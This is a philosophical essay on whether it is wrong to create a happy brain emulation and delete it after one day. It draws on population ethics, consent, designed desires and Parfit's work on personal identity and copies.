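Defenders of neutrality can reply that "neutral" means "not comparable" rather than "equally good". Views with a range of critical levels already treat Never run and One day as not comparable, and a person-affecting view can extend this to every happy life, however long. Broome's third step then no longer follows. If two things are each exactly as good as a third, they must be equally good, but this isn't true of two things that each can't be compared with a third. For example, we may be unable to rank either of two novels against a symphony and still judge one novel slightly better than the other.

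On this reply, Keep running is better than One day, and Never run is not comparable with either. If the creator may choose any option unless a better one is available, then Never run and Keep running are both permissible, and One day is not.

Arrhenius thinks people who appeal to incomparability concede too much. In one of his cases, a country can adopt an energy policy that slightly benefits its present citizens but whose waste will leave a future population in misery. Without the policy, different people would exist in the future and have very good lives. If we can never compare outcomes for people who exist in only one of them, we cannot say that the policy makes things worse. Arrhenius calls that "crazy" and adds that it doesn't help anyone who has to choose. The objection is serious for energy policy, but less so for the creator, who can still compare One day with Keep running because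 the same emulation exists in both.

We might try to avoid incomparability by ranking two outcomes only by their effects on those who exist in both. Arrhenius shows that this produces a circular ranking. Suppose a computer has room for two emulations and the creator has three unused files, called Ana, Ben and Cleo.

| Option | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | does not exist |
| B | does not exist | 10 | 5 |
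| C | 5 | does not exist | 10 |

Only Ben exists in both A and B, and he is better off in B, so B is better than A. Only Cleo exists in both B and C, and she is better off in C, so C is better than B. Only Ana exists in both C and A, and she is better off in A, so A is better than C. Each option is therefore worse than one of the others, and a creator who always switched to a better option would never stop switching.

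Another way to answer Broome is to give up a single ranking of outcomes that holds whatever the options are. Neutrality might be a claim only about what we may do, and that might depend on which options we have. If the creator can choose only between Never run and One day, both are permissible, and the same is true if the only options are Never run and Keep running. Nothing follows about a choice among all three. If One day and Keep running were each exactly as good as Never run, they would have to be as good as each other, but permissibility in separate choices doesn't combine in this way.

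### Measuring harm against the best available option

Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops a view of this kind, and describes it as close to a quantitative version of one that Melinda Roberts published in 1998. To apply it, we first find each person's peak, the highest level of lifetime wellbeing they would have under any available option. For this purpose, options under which they don't exist count as 0. The harm an option does to someone who exists under it is their peak minus the level they get:

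harm of an option = Σ (peakᵢ − wᵢ), summed over everyone who exists under that option

An option is permissible if no other option does less total harm.

| Option | Emulation's level | Emulation's peak | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | none | not counted | 0 |
| One day | 1 | 10,000 | 9,999 |
| Keep running | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Never run and Keep running tie at zero, so both are permissible, and One day is wrong. Unlike a presentist, someone who holds this view can object at 8 a.m. to One day, because the emulation would exist under that option and be worse off than it could have been.

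The view also implies the asymmetry. If the only alternative to Never run were one miserable day worth −1, the emulation's peak would be 0, and starting it would do 1 unit of harm. If the only alternative were one happy day, the peak would be 1, and starting it would do no harm. One day is therefore permissible if Keep running is unavailable.

A creator could try to use this by making Keep running unavailable. Meacham judges an option against the others available to a particular agent at a particular time. If the only computer for hire shuts down at midnight, and the creator cannot save or move the file, One day does no harm. But suppose that at 7 a.m. the creator chose this computer over one that could have run for decades, intending to start the emulation an hour later. By 8 a.m. the creator can no longer provide the long life, so starting the emulation is harmless given the options available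 then. The choice at 7 a.m. was harmful, because it was part of a course of action that gave somebody 9,999 fewer days than the creator could have given them.

The main worry about the view is that adding an option changes how the other options compare. If the only options are Never run and One day, they are equally acceptable. If Keep running is also available, One day becomes wrong while Never run remains permissible. Ordinarily, if someone doesn't mind whether they have tea or coffee, the offer of cocoa shouldn't make coffee unacceptable.

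Meacham defends this feature with Parfit's puzzle about adding people, which the three worlds from the argument for a huge population of one-day lives can illustrate. The first had 1,000 people with 25,000 happy days each, the second added another 1,000 people with 5,000 each, and the third gave all 2,000 people 16,000 each. If the choice is between the first and second worlds, neither involves any harm. If it is between the second and third, the second involves 11 million units of harm, because 1,000 people each fall 11,000 days short, and the third involves 9 million, so we should choose the third. If it is between the first and third, the first involves no harm and the third still involves 9 million, so we should choose the first.

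Most people make these judgements about each pair, but no fixed ranking of the three worlds fits them all. When all three worlds are available, the first again does no harm, so it is the only permissible choice. Someone who minimises harm can therefore accept each judgement without ending up with the enormous population of one-day lives. The drawback is that what we may do depends on which options we have. That seems acceptable in the one-day case too, because giving someone a single day is much harder to criticise if you can't give them more.

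The creator might instead avoid harming anyone by using different files. Suppose they could run Ana's file for one day or Ben's for 10,000 days, but could not run Ana's for longer. Ana's peak is then 1, so giving her one day harms nobody. Meacham avoids this result by pairing people across outcomes. He pairs those who already exist with themselves, and as many of the rest as possible with someone in the other outcome. Ana's one day is then compared with Ben's 10,000 as if they were the same person, so running her file does 9,999 units of harm. This gives a sensible answer, but it uses the word "harm" loosely, since Ana could not have had a longer life.

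The view is also sensitive to risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a scanning error will make the emulation miserable, in which case the creator would delete it after one day worth −1. If we average the harm across the possible outcomes, starting the emulation has an expected harm of 0.05. Never run has none, so starting would be wrong even with a 95% chance of 10,000 happy days. Meacham suggests that we could instead measure harm by a person's expected wellbeing, which here is about 9,500, so Keep running does no harm. The second method seems better, because the first would make it wrong for almost anyone to have a child.

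Arrhenius discusses a compromise suggested by Julian Savulescu, which counts everyone's wellbeing but subtracts something when people are worse off than they could have been. If each happy day adds 1 unit and each lost happy day subtracts 1, One day is worth 1 − 9,999 = −9,998, Never run is worth 0, and Keep running is worth 10,000. One day still comes last if each lost day subtracts only a thousandth of a unit.

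Unlike Meacham's view, this one can favour starting a happy emulation, but it can also rank a shorter life above a longer one. Suppose the creator could run Ana for 10,000 days, Ana for 5,000 or Ben for 4,000. If each day lived adds 1 unit and each day lost subtracts 1, running Ana for 5,000 days scores zero because she loses another 5,000, while running Ben scores 4,000 because he could not have had more days. Arrhenius finds results like this very counterintuitive.

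### When complaints conflict

Minimising harm works well when only the emulation is involved, but it gives worse answers when several people's interests conflict. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell and Kaczmarek, 2026) illustrates this with a case from Jacob Ross.

| Option | Anne | Bob | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | does not exist | 9 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 990 |
| 3 | −2,000 | 1,000 | 2,010 |

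Option 1 does the least harm, so the harm-minimising view requires it. But option 2 is better for Anne than option 1 and gives Bob a good life. The only objection to it is that Bob could have had an even better life under option 3, which would be terrible for Anne. If we choose option 1 because of Bob's complaint, he doesn't get to live at all. Joe Horton calls this a backfiring objection.

Acting on the emulation's complaint about One day means choosing Keep running, which gives the emulation a longer life and makes nobody worse off. Theories that avoid the problem in Ross's case can therefore still imply that One day is wrong. On Horton's theory, a person can reasonably object to an option only if there is an alternative that is better for them, that contains more total wellbeing, and that nobody else can reasonably object to. (Horton states the condition about total wellbeing more precisely,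 to deal with changes in who exists.) Thornley reports an example of Horton's with the same structure as the one-day case, in which we can create nobody, create Amy with a life worth 1, or create Amy with a life worth 100. Horton thinks that creating nobody is permissible and that giving Amy the life worth 1 is wrong.

Thornley argues that theories based on complaints still go wrong in other cases. To adapt one of them, suppose a creator has two unused emulation files, Amy and Bobby. The creator can run Amy for one happy day, run both for 49 days each, or run Bobby for 100 days. On Horton's theory, Bobby can reasonably object to the second option because he could have had 100 days. Amy would object to her single day, but the only better option for her is the one Bobby can object to, so her complaint fails. The theory therefore permits running Amy for one day and forbids running both for 49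 days each. Thornley finds this implausible, and it is especially awkward for anyone who hoped the theory would protect short-lived emulations.

Thornley also criticizes a theory by Abelard Podgorski, which weighs complaints by comparing two options at a time and lets the happiness of new people partly offset them. This theory also rules out One day in the original case. But suppose the creator can either give Amy 100 happy days, or give Amy a life worth 0 and Bobby 2 happy days. Amy has a complaint of 100 against the second option. Subtracting Bobby's 2 days still leaves 98, so the theory says the second option is wrong.

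A third option is to run Bobby alone for one day. The second option beats the third because it gives Bobby an extra day, but the first doesn't beat the third, because Bobby doesn't exist under the first. On Podgorski's theory, an option is wrong only if some other option beats both it and everything it beats. Once the third option is available, the first no longer does this, so the second becomes permissible even though it takes everything from Amy.

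Campbell and Kaczmarek go further and prove that a problem arises for any theory on which an option is permissible if it leaves nobody worse off than they could have been and gives nobody an avoidable life that is worse than nothing. Their proof uses a choice like the following, in which Ella exists whichever option is chosen.

| Option | Ella | A very large number of other people |
|---|---|---|
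| 1 | −9 | do not exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

If only options 1 and 3 were available, option 1 would harm nobody, so it would be permissible and option 3 would not be required. Adding option 2 shouldn't change that, because it would be absurd to spare Ella the harm of option 1 by making her even worse off. With all three available, option 1 seems clearly wrong, since it creates only misery when everyone could have had a good life. But option 2 leaves each of the other people 999 units short of what they could have had. If there are enough of them, and the loss to each is large enough, option 2 seems wrong too. Options 1 and 2 then both seem wrong, yet option 3 is not required. So either at least one of the options that seemed wrong is permissible, or the agent cannot avoid acting wrongly.

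A defender could accept option 2, however many people lose out, because Ella's existence doesn't depend on the choice and theirs does. Campbell and Kaczmarek reply with a simpler case, in which we can give someone a fantastic life, give the same person a life barely worth living, or create nobody. They think choosing the barely good life is impermissible, and that we can't defend it by pointing out that the person would otherwise not have existed. If they are right, a creator who chooses One day can't defend that choice this way either.

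Their theorem casts more doubt on the claim that Never run is permissible. They conclude that any theory that supports the asymmetry will probably face the same problem, and the asymmetry is what frees the creator from any duty to start the emulation. Thornley reaches a similar conclusion in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, which argues against every view on which creating happy people is permissible but not required. If these arguments succeed, the creator may have had a reason to start the emulation and still has no excuse for deleting it.

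## Whether a plan or consent given beforehand excuses the ending

The creator may say that judging the deletion on its own is unfair. Starting the emulation and deleting it at midnight were parts of one plan, and the creator would never have started it without intending to delete it. If the plan as a whole gave the emulation a happy day, perhaps it has no grounds for complaint.

### The package argument

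In steps, the creator's defence runs as follows:

1. The creator could permissibly have made nobody.
2. The emulation is no worse off than if the creator had never made it, because its one day was good.
3. The creator would not have made it without the plan to delete it after a day.
4. So the emulation has no complaint about the plan, and the creator may carry it out.

The first three claims are fairly safe. A maximiser who holds the total view would say the creator should have made somebody, and Benatar would say even a happy day left the emulation worse off. Most people would disagree with both, and we can stipulate that this creator would not have acted without the plan. The problem is the conclusion, which needs two more assumptions. One is that nobody can complain about treatment that was a condition of their existing, as long as their life is good overall. The other is that anyone who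 may adopt a plan may also carry out each part of it later.

People have mostly used this argument to defend eating meat. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, describe a steer that grazes happily until the rancher kills it for meat. The rancher would not have bred it otherwise, so its death was a condition of its life, and the arrangement as a whole seems good for the steer. McMahan calls the practice "benign carnivorism". In its most favourable form, the animals live for a considerable part of their natural lifespan, lose comparatively little by dying, and have only weak mental links to the future they lose. An adult emulation that gets one day out of 10,000 meets none of these conditions.

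McMahan thinks that the argument fails even for the steer. Suppose one animal provides a meal for twenty people, who would otherwise eat a well-made dish of plants. If each spends five minutes tasting the meat, the animal's death gives them a total of 100 minutes of slightly greater pleasure. The animal would otherwise have lived several more years, eating several meals a day and enjoying them at least as much as the diners enjoy theirs. Even if we heavily discount its interest in living because it is only weakly linked to its future, that interest seems greater than theirs in eating meat.

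McMahan rejects the defense that the animal would never have lived if nobody had planned to eat it. He argues that by the time the rancher kills it, the animal has an interest in living, and the good years the rancher gave it do not justify the killing. If they did, parents could justify killing their children in the same way.

The defender can also say that we should judge the practice as a whole, since breeding, feeding and killing the animal are together good for it. McMahan compares this with nuclear deterrence. Suppose a government may build a device that automatically destroys any country that strikes first, because the device will very probably prevent an attack that is otherwise likely. The government may also try to prevent the attack by threatening to retaliate. But if the threat fails and the missiles land, it may not annihilate the enemy's population, because doing so would serve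 no purpose, even though it had a good reason to make the threat. McMahan concludes that whether an act is permissible depends on the reasons for it at the time. An earlier commitment, such as a promise, can sometimes change what we ought to do later, but a promise to kill an innocent person doesn't make the killing permissible. So at 11 p.m. the creator has to weigh 9,999 happy days against whatever stopping would gain.

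The creator might also argue that an emulation that refuses to be shut down is a free rider. If creators had to keep every emulation running, they would make fewer of them, so its refusal would undermine the practice that gave it life. But a free rider takes a benefit and then avoids the burden that comes with it, and the emulation never had the chance to decline the benefit. Nobody thinks we may kill tax evaders, even though they had a choice.

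### The robot, the nine-year-old and the debt

Schwitzgebel and Garza test the argument on a robot with a human-like mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to spend the $10 a month on a magazine subscription instead. The robot protests that it is as worthy of continued existence as its owner. The owner calls it an ingrate and says it should be thankful for the time it has had. Schwitzgebel and Garza call this defence the objection from existential debt.

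Schwitzgebel and Garza compare an owner who ends an artificial mind with Ana and Vijay, whose son lives happily until his ninth birthday. The parents then decide they would rather buy a boat than keep paying for him. Nobody else can easily be found to look after him, so they kill him painlessly. The parents argue that he had eight happy years, and that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Schwitzgebel and Garza reject this defense for both the parents and the owner. They think a child may in some sense owe his existence to his parents, but that this does not entitle the parents to end it. In their view, making a mind with human abilities and expectations of a future is about as serious and irrevocable as having a child.

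Neither story quite fits the package argument, because the robot's owner and the boy's parents had no plan to kill anyone when they began. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes a case with such a plan. Two parents have a child only on the understanding that they will kill it painlessly at nine and spend the money on other things. The child might well prefer this life to none. The parents can truthfully say they planned the killing from the start, but this makes them look worse, if anything.

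A better purpose than a boat doesn't seem to make the plan acceptable. McMahan imagines a world that allows only enough births to replace the dead and has a chronic shortage of organs. People agree to allow some extra births, on condition that doctors painlessly kill the extra people at fifty and give their organs to patients under thirty. These people have good lives, owe their existence to the scheme, and lose fewer years than the patients gain. McMahan thinks the scheme is clearly wrong, because persons have rights that protect them from being used in this way.

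He doesn't think animals have the same rights. He believes it could be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but not to kill one child to save two others. On his view, whether it is wrong to delete an emulated mouse would depend on comparing the interests at stake, while an emulated human adult would have a right not to be killed, regardless of that comparison.

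Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that "an existing person has claims", even against those who created that person in order to violate those claims. Parents therefore can't do whatever they like to a child just because its life remains worth having. Critics object that Nozick never explains why young children have such claims, since he ties rights to abilities that children don't yet have, such as planning a life. This objection doesn't apply to an adult emulation, which already has those abilities.

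Schwitzgebel and Garza go further and argue that it is the creator who owes the emulation. People who deliberately make a conscious being take on responsibility for its welfare, so they owe it more than they owe a stranger. They are partly like its parents, though an emulation may have mature judgement from the start. If the emulation lives in a simulated world, its creator is more like a god, because the creator can change its surroundings, moods and past.

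### Kavka's slave child and the non-identity problem

Ana and Vijay's son would have been better off if they had kept him. The wrong is harder to explain when the only alternative to a bad deal is never existing. *The Ethics of Procreation* (2010) retells Gregory Kavka's story of a couple who want a $50,000 yacht. To pay for it, they sign a contract to have a child and hand him over as a slave, knowing they can't back out. The master turns out to be fairly enlightened, and the child grows up with a life he considers worth living. The couple seem to have done something terrible, but the child would not have existed without the contract.

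This is an example of the non-identity problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, it arises from two plausible ideas. One is that an act can be wrong only if it is bad for someone. The other, which Kavka called the precariousness of existence, is that if your parents had conceived a child even a few seconds earlier or later, they would probably have had somebody else. In Derek Parfit's best-known example, a community uses up its natural resources, which makes life much worse after two centuries. But if it had conserved them, different people would have been born, so if the lives in the poorer future are worth living, it is hard to say whom the community has harmed.

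The creator can use the same reasoning to defend starting the emulation, but not to defend deleting it, because by then the emulation already exists. The slave child's position would be similar if the couple could still cancel the contract after his birth and chose not to. Kavka's story more closely resembles the case of a creator who starts an emulation that nobody will be able to save.

Even there, the defence works only if an act must leave someone worse off to be wrong. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, gives an everyday counterexample. A husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table because he thinks she should eat something healthier. On balance this may do her no harm, and may even do her good, but it was her decision and he shouldn't have made it for her.

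If an act can wrong people without leaving them worse off, we still need to explain why creating the slave child wrongs the child. Kavka's explanation extends Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, so that it also covers bringing people into existence. Bales prefers Doran Smolkin's account, on which we wrong people by causing them to exist without some of the central goods of a flourishing life. The slave child lacks autonomy. A one-day emulation also lacks some of these goods, such as lasting friendship, so Smolkin's account seems to condemn starting it.

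That account may condemn too much, since it could also condemn a couple who knowingly have a child whose illness will kill it at two. Bales considers a similar worry about children born into slavery or a repressive society. He replies that raising children gives meaning to many people's lives, so they have a broad right to have children. He doubts that anyone has a similar right to create AIs.

Bradley and Saad draw the same contrast when they charge the company that makes Emma with "wrongful creation". The company makes her because she will be useful, not because it plans to love her, and it can foresee most of the harm it will do to her. Raising a child can also be part of a good life for a parent, but a company has no wellbeing. How far the charge applies in the one-day case depends on the creator's motives. Someone who only wanted to give another mind a happy day would escape part of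 it, though it would be odd for that person to refuse the mind a second day.

Bradley and Saad treat "wrongful destruction" as a separate wrong. They say that, under common-sense morality, destroying a person seriously wrongs that person unless there is a special excuse such as self-defence. Emma's makers could hardly plead self-defence, even if they claimed that she was dangerous. Many of the copies they deleted were too confused to threaten anybody, and the makers knowingly created any danger there was.

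They also reject the idea that giving the emulation pleasure beforehand can make up for the wrong. In an example they quote from Schwitzgebel, you steal $1,000 from a colleague and can't justify it by pointing out that you once supported her for a large pay rise, even if she gained far more from the rise than she lost by the theft. On their view, the happy day doesn't justify the shutdown either. And if killing someone wrongs them however little they lose, as McMahan holds in the case of a person with only a day left to live, the creator needs an excuse even when the loss is small.

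### A program that stops by itself

The creator might avoid killing the emulation at night by building the shutdown into its design. McMahan considers a similar case in which farmers breed cattle whose genes make them drop dead, healthy and contented, at the age when they taste best. The farmers would raise them kindly and then collect the bodies. Nobody would have to kill an animal against its interests, because the farmers would only choose whether to create it. The genes wouldn't shorten any animal's life either, since a longer-lived animal would have been a different one. McMahan finds it hard to see what could be wrong with this.

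McMahan is less comfortable with the human version, in which the extra people in the organ scheme have genes that kill them at fifty. This also seems wrong, but he struggles to say why. It doesn't seem to violate their rights, since we wouldn't blame a couple for having a child if any child of theirs would inherit a defect that was fatal at fifty. Creating people who will live longer is not clearly better, because in this world they would add to the overcrowding without relieving the organ shortage. Creating a group of people bound to die early conflicts with equality, but McMahan doubts this is serious enough to explain the reaction. He also considers the objection that the scheme uses people, and notes that it may not apply if doctors take organs only from those who freely agree.

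McMahan then asks how we would feel if the gene were natural. If some people carried a gene that killed them at fifty, most of us would want to help parents screen for it. If a breed of cattle had a similar gene, we might be pleased, and we would feel no more need to remove it than to make mice live as long as elephants. He isn't sure whether to trust this difference in our reactions.

The view that breeding the cattle is wrong is hard to justify. It requires a theory of population ethics on which it is wrong to create a good short life when the alternative is a different, longer life or none. It also requires an account of welfare that determines whether an animal of a short-lived breed is badly off because other breeds live longer. The person-affecting views that most firmly rule out One day are little help here, because they rule it out on the grounds that the same emulation could have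 had more life.

The creator can claim this defence only if the emulation could not have lived longer. McMahan assumes that there is no antidote to the cattle's genes, but a creator can cancel an ordinary timer, and one who lets it run out is letting someone die who would be easy to save. Even a timer that nobody can cancel is a few lines of code that the creator could have left out. The same mind would still have existed, and it could have run for decades.

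Setting such a timer is therefore more like planting a bomb than like breeding short-lived cattle. A landlord who rigs a boiler to explode in ten years kills whoever is living there at the time, including any child born after he rigged it, even if he does nothing further. The creator will point out that those children would have existed anyway, whereas this emulation would not have existed without the timer. But that is true only because the creator chose not to make it without one, while the cattle could not have existed without their genes, whatever the farmers wanted. It is odd to excuse an act by saying that one wasn't willing to do better.

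The defence does apply to a mind that nobody could keep running for more than a day. If making such a mind is wrong, the explanation must be one that McMahan finds inadequate for people who die at fifty, although the objection from equality is much stronger when the limit is a day.

### How long the creator must keep paying

If deleting the emulation is wrong, its creator seems to have to pay to keep it running. Jim Davies raises this problem in Scientific American's *We Shouldn't Try to Make Conscious Software*. Each run of a program creates a separate instance, and Davies asks whether we would have to keep that instance running forever if it is what is conscious. Developers start and stop a program repeatedly to find its faults. At the robot's price of $10 a month, a team that tested a conscious program 500 times would owe $5,000 a month indefinitely. Davies at first takes this as a reason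 not to make conscious software if we can avoid it.

But nobody owes even a child endless support. Schwitzgebel and Garza say that creators must either support the being they have made or send it out into the world with a fair chance of a satisfactory life. McMahan similarly says that people who create a dependent creature, such as a farm animal that could not survive in the wild, must arrange for its care, and shouldn't create it if they are unwilling to. Parents can place a child for adoption, and a creator could likewise pass the emulation to someone who will run it. The emulation could also earn enough to cover its running costs, since $10 a month is about 33 cents a day. This would be a poor solution if the creator were the only possible employer, because an emulation that must work or be deleted can't bargain over its wages.

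The creator also can't escape the duty by cancelling the electricity contract and letting the power company cut off the power, just as Ana and Vijay would have behaved no better if they had stopped buying food.

If the creator runs out of money and nobody else will pay, the least drastic response is to pause the emulation and store its state. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) recommends permanently storing the final states of today's most advanced AIs in case someone can later revive them and give them better lives, and suggests that about 0.1% of the budget might be a reasonable amount to spend on this. Building the robot would cost $1,000 and running it for 10,000 days would cost about $3,300 more. Storage at 0.1% of that total would cost roughly $4, so very few creators could honestly say that they had no choice but to delete the emulation.

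Many people would say that the creator may create no emulation or give one a long life, but may not create one and shut it down after a day. The philosopher Joe Horton has shown that judgements with this pattern can create what he calls the all-or-nothing problem. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child by letting the rubble crush your arms, or save both with the same injury. It seems permissible to do nothing, because losing both arms is a lot to ask. It seems wrong to save only one child when you could save both without further injury. It then appears that if you aren't going to save both, you ought to save neither, which can't be right.

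The creator could object that the critic's view leads to the same absurdity. A critic who forbids One day but allows Never run is telling a creator who won't pay for 10,000 days to give the emulation none. Yet this advice is much easier to accept than leaving both children under the rubble, because doing nothing in Horton's case means that a child you could have saved dies, whereas if the creator does nothing, nobody dies and nobody exists to miss out on the happy day.

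Horton's own solution is that the sacrifice excuses you from saving anyone only if you are unwilling to make it. If you are willing to lose your arms to save one child, you ought to save both. It is wrong to save only one precisely because saving the second requires no further sacrifice. The same reasoning would apply to a creator who was willing to build the emulation and could then run it for free, but running it costs money. If One day were wrong for Horton's reason alone, a charge of $10 a month might be enough to make it permissible. Few people who object to the deletion would change their minds over $10. Unlike Horton's case, the deletion involves killing, and they think the creator may not kill someone to save that sort of money.

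### Consent from the person scanned and from the emulation

A patient's consent lets surgeons do things that would otherwise be assault, so the creator might hope that consent could also excuse deleting the emulation. Suppose Maya lets a laboratory scan her brain and signs a form allowing the laboratory to run the emulation for a day and then delete it.

Whether Maya can consent for the emulation depends partly on who the emulation is. Bostrom and Shulman think that an emulation can count as the survival of the person it copies, like waking from a coma. If so, the emulation is Maya, and she can change her mind, just as a patient can call off an operation at the last minute. If the emulation is somebody new, Maya has no more right to sign away its life than her sister's. In either case, the consent form can't settle whether the laboratory may shut the emulation down at 11 p.m. The form can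 still matter if the emulation remembers signing it and still agrees with the reasons.

In the one-day case, the emulation can't remember agreeing to be shut down, because it doesn't expect to end. To keep the ending a surprise, the laboratory would have to scan Maya before telling her about the plan, so the emulation would wake up without having agreed to it. For an emulation like Emma, who began as an average of thousands of volunteers, no single person could have agreed beforehand.

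The laboratory could ask the emulation for consent on the morning of its simulated day. Bradley and Saad point out that this is too late for consent to being created. They add that consent has to be informed and has to last, so agreement in the morning is not enough if the emulation changes its mind by evening. They also note that we demand much stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine operation for their own good. The emulation would lose far more than a kidney donor does and get nothing in return.

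Suppose the emulation understands all this and still calmly agrees at 11 p.m. to be deleted. Deleting it would resemble helping a healthy adult to die. Many people who support assisted dying would object, because they support it for patients whose remaining life would be bad. Bostrom and Shulman say that an AI capable of informed consent should not be put to work without it, but that such consent isn't always enough to protect the AI. They worry especially about makers engineering an AI's consent, and about an unusually compliant mind that copies itself to meet demand.

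An emulation can be glad to have existed, and forgive the creator for starting it, without agreeing to be deleted. The creator might ask only whether it is glad, and it probably is. Some philosophers have wondered whether people who owe their lives to a policy could waive any complaint against it, and Bostrom and Shulman think creators should design and treat AIs so that they are likely to approve of having been created. But being glad to exist gives the emulation a reason to want to keep existing.

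### A mind designed to agree

A creator could build an emulation that wants to be deleted. Schwitzgebel discusses a comic parallel from Douglas Adams's *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe*, in which a talking cow recommends parts of its own body to diners and then cheerfully goes off to shoot itself. The diners who order steak argue that it is better to eat an animal that wants to be eaten than one that doesn't.

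Schwitzgebel thinks the cow lacks self-respect, because it doesn't see that its life is worth more than somebody's dinner. He accepts that a soldier may admirably fall on a grenade to save a child's life, but thinks it would be a mistake for the soldier to die to save only the child's left hand. It would be worse to create a mind with human abilities that destroyed itself to test the temperature of a can of soda, even if it did so happily. By this standard, something is badly wrong with an emulation that would gladly die to save its creator $10 a month, and the creator is at fault.

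Bales reaches a similar conclusion by considering autonomy. He borrows Alfred Mele's example of Ann, a hard-working graduate student, and Beth, an easy-going one. A dean hypnotises Beth until her values match Ann's. The two women now want the same things, but only Ann's desires are her own, so autonomy must depend partly on where desires come from. Bales argues that AI servants would lack autonomy because everything they want derives from what some human wants, and their makers gave them these desires because it suited the makers.

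Bales is writing about servants that enjoy their work, so only part of the argument applies to minds that agree to die. An emulation might want to stop at midnight because it thinks a single perfect day makes the best kind of life, and that desire doesn't derive from anyone else's. But if the creator gave it the desire so that it wouldn't object to being shut down, the emulation is in much the same position as Beth.

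Others see less wrong with designing what a mind wants. Steve Petersen has argued that it can be permissible to make artificial people who desire above all to serve us, and Bostrom and Shulman say that giving AIs specific motivations isn't generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. Schwitzgebel accepts that classical utilitarians will probably not be persuaded, since a world full of delighted servants contains much pleasure. Those utilitarians would still object to this emulation, because it would have enjoyed the next 9,999 days if its creator had made it willing to live them.

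Human beings get their values from parents and schools, so the fact that someone else shaped a person's values can't be enough to invalidate their consent. Schwitzgebel argues that a person should have a long childhood in which to question and perhaps reject those values, and that an AI with a comparable mind should have the same opportunity before it chooses to sacrifice itself. A one-day emulation can't have this opportunity, because it would be shut down long before it could reflect properly on whether it wanted to be. It may remember a rebellious childhood, but if its creator has edited what it wants, those memories are no evidence that it chose its own values.

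### Hiding the ending

A creator who doesn't ask for consent has to hide the planned shutdown from the emulation all day. Silence may be enough at first, but the emulation will probably mention tomorrow. If it asks to be woken early to finish a painting, the creator must either tell it the truth or lie.

The best excuse for keeping the shutdown secret from the emulation is that knowing would ruin its day. If it spent half the day in dread, the day might be worth half as much or less, so a hedonist would tell the creator to keep quiet. Doctors used to hide fatal diagnoses for the same reason. Most now think patients have a right to know, partly because people with little time left may want to spend it differently. The emulation, too, might have wanted to write a letter instead of doing a crossword.

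The creator's position is also much worse than the doctor's. The doctor did not cause the illness and usually can't cure it, whereas the creator planned the death, could call it off, and is hiding it from the only person with a strong reason to object. Bradley and Saad count deception as a separate wrong in their case against Emma's makers because the makers deceive her on an enormous scale and mainly for their own benefit. Their argument doesn't rely on the view that every lie is wrong. One day's silence is a far smaller deception and is partly for the emulation's sake, though it also spares the creator from hearing the emulation ask to live.

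We can test how much the secrecy matters by separating it from the deletion. If the creator keeps the plan secret but cancels the deletion at midnight, the emulation may be angry when it learns about the plan, but it has lost very little. If the creator reveals the plan at breakfast and then deletes the emulation over its protests, the creator hasn't deceived it, but the deletion is no easier to defend.

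## When a copy or a backup means that nobody has died

In the cases discussed so far, nothing of the emulation remains after it is deleted. People worry much less about deleting a document when they have another copy, and the creator may hope the same is true of a mind. Whether a copy makes the deletion less worrying depends on what the copy contains and whether anybody will ever run it.

### A mind that exists nowhere else

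In the one-day case, no other mind shares the emulation's memories or would carry out its plans, so deletion deprives it of all 9,999 happy days it would otherwise have had.

A mind can be unique even if the people it came from are alive. Emma came from thousands of volunteers, and each of them might recognise a habit or a turn of phrase in her, but none could finish her letters the way she would. It is more plausible that an emulation of one particular person still exists elsewhere, as long as that person is alive.

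### A copy of someone who lives on

Suppose the laboratory scans Maya's brain at 8 a.m. on Monday without hurting her. She goes to work. The emulation, which remembers lying down in the scanner, spends a happy day in a simulated seaside town, and at midnight the laboratory deletes it. Maya goes on living, with no memory of the emulation's day.

Derek Parfit invented a close parallel, which he summarises in *A Response* (1987). In teletransportation, a scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica out of new matter. In the branch-line case, a newer scanner does not destroy his brain or body, so he can talk to his replica, but he then learns that he is about to die. The replica tells him not to worry, because it will look after his children and write the book he has planned, and his friends may never know the difference.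 In the original version, Parfit has a heart attack a few days later and the replica lives for another forty years. The emulation is in the dying man's position, and Maya is in the replica's.

Parfit accepts that the replica is somebody else, since it feels nothing when he pinches himself. But he argues that his prospect is about as good as ordinary survival, rather than almost as bad as ordinary death.

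Parfit's main argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) uses a case in which surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both of the people who wake up have his memories and character. His relation to each of them contains everything he would need to survive, and if only one of them existed, we would say that he had survived. He can't be both, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one rather than the other, so the best description is that he is neither. Yet it is hard to believe that this is as bad as dying. He concludes that what matters in survival is having the right links of memory, character and intention to somebody in the future, rather than being the same person.

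Parfit also argues that it doesn't matter what produces the psychological links. Artificial eyes would be as good as natural ones if they gave blind people the same visual sensations and equally true beliefs about what was in front of them. He thinks a brain likewise matters to us because it carries our psychology, and an exact duplicate would do just as well.

On the opposing view, the copy is a separate person from the first moment, and its death is as bad as anyone else's. If Maya has a toothache on Monday, the emulation doesn't feel it, and its swim doesn't cheer her up. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit himself distinguishes being exactly similar from being one and the same, since two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. Smashing one destroys a ball, even if others look just like it.

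Our judgements about blame also suggest that we see copies as separate people. Suppose Parfit committed a serious crime before the scan, and a court convicts his replica, Backup. Backup protests that he didn't choose to resemble Parfit and can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed. Parfit expects most people to side with Backup, and thinks this shows that they believe identity involves some deep fact beyond the psychological links. He denies that such a fact exists, and concludes that if only this fact could make people deserve punishment, nobody ever deserves it.

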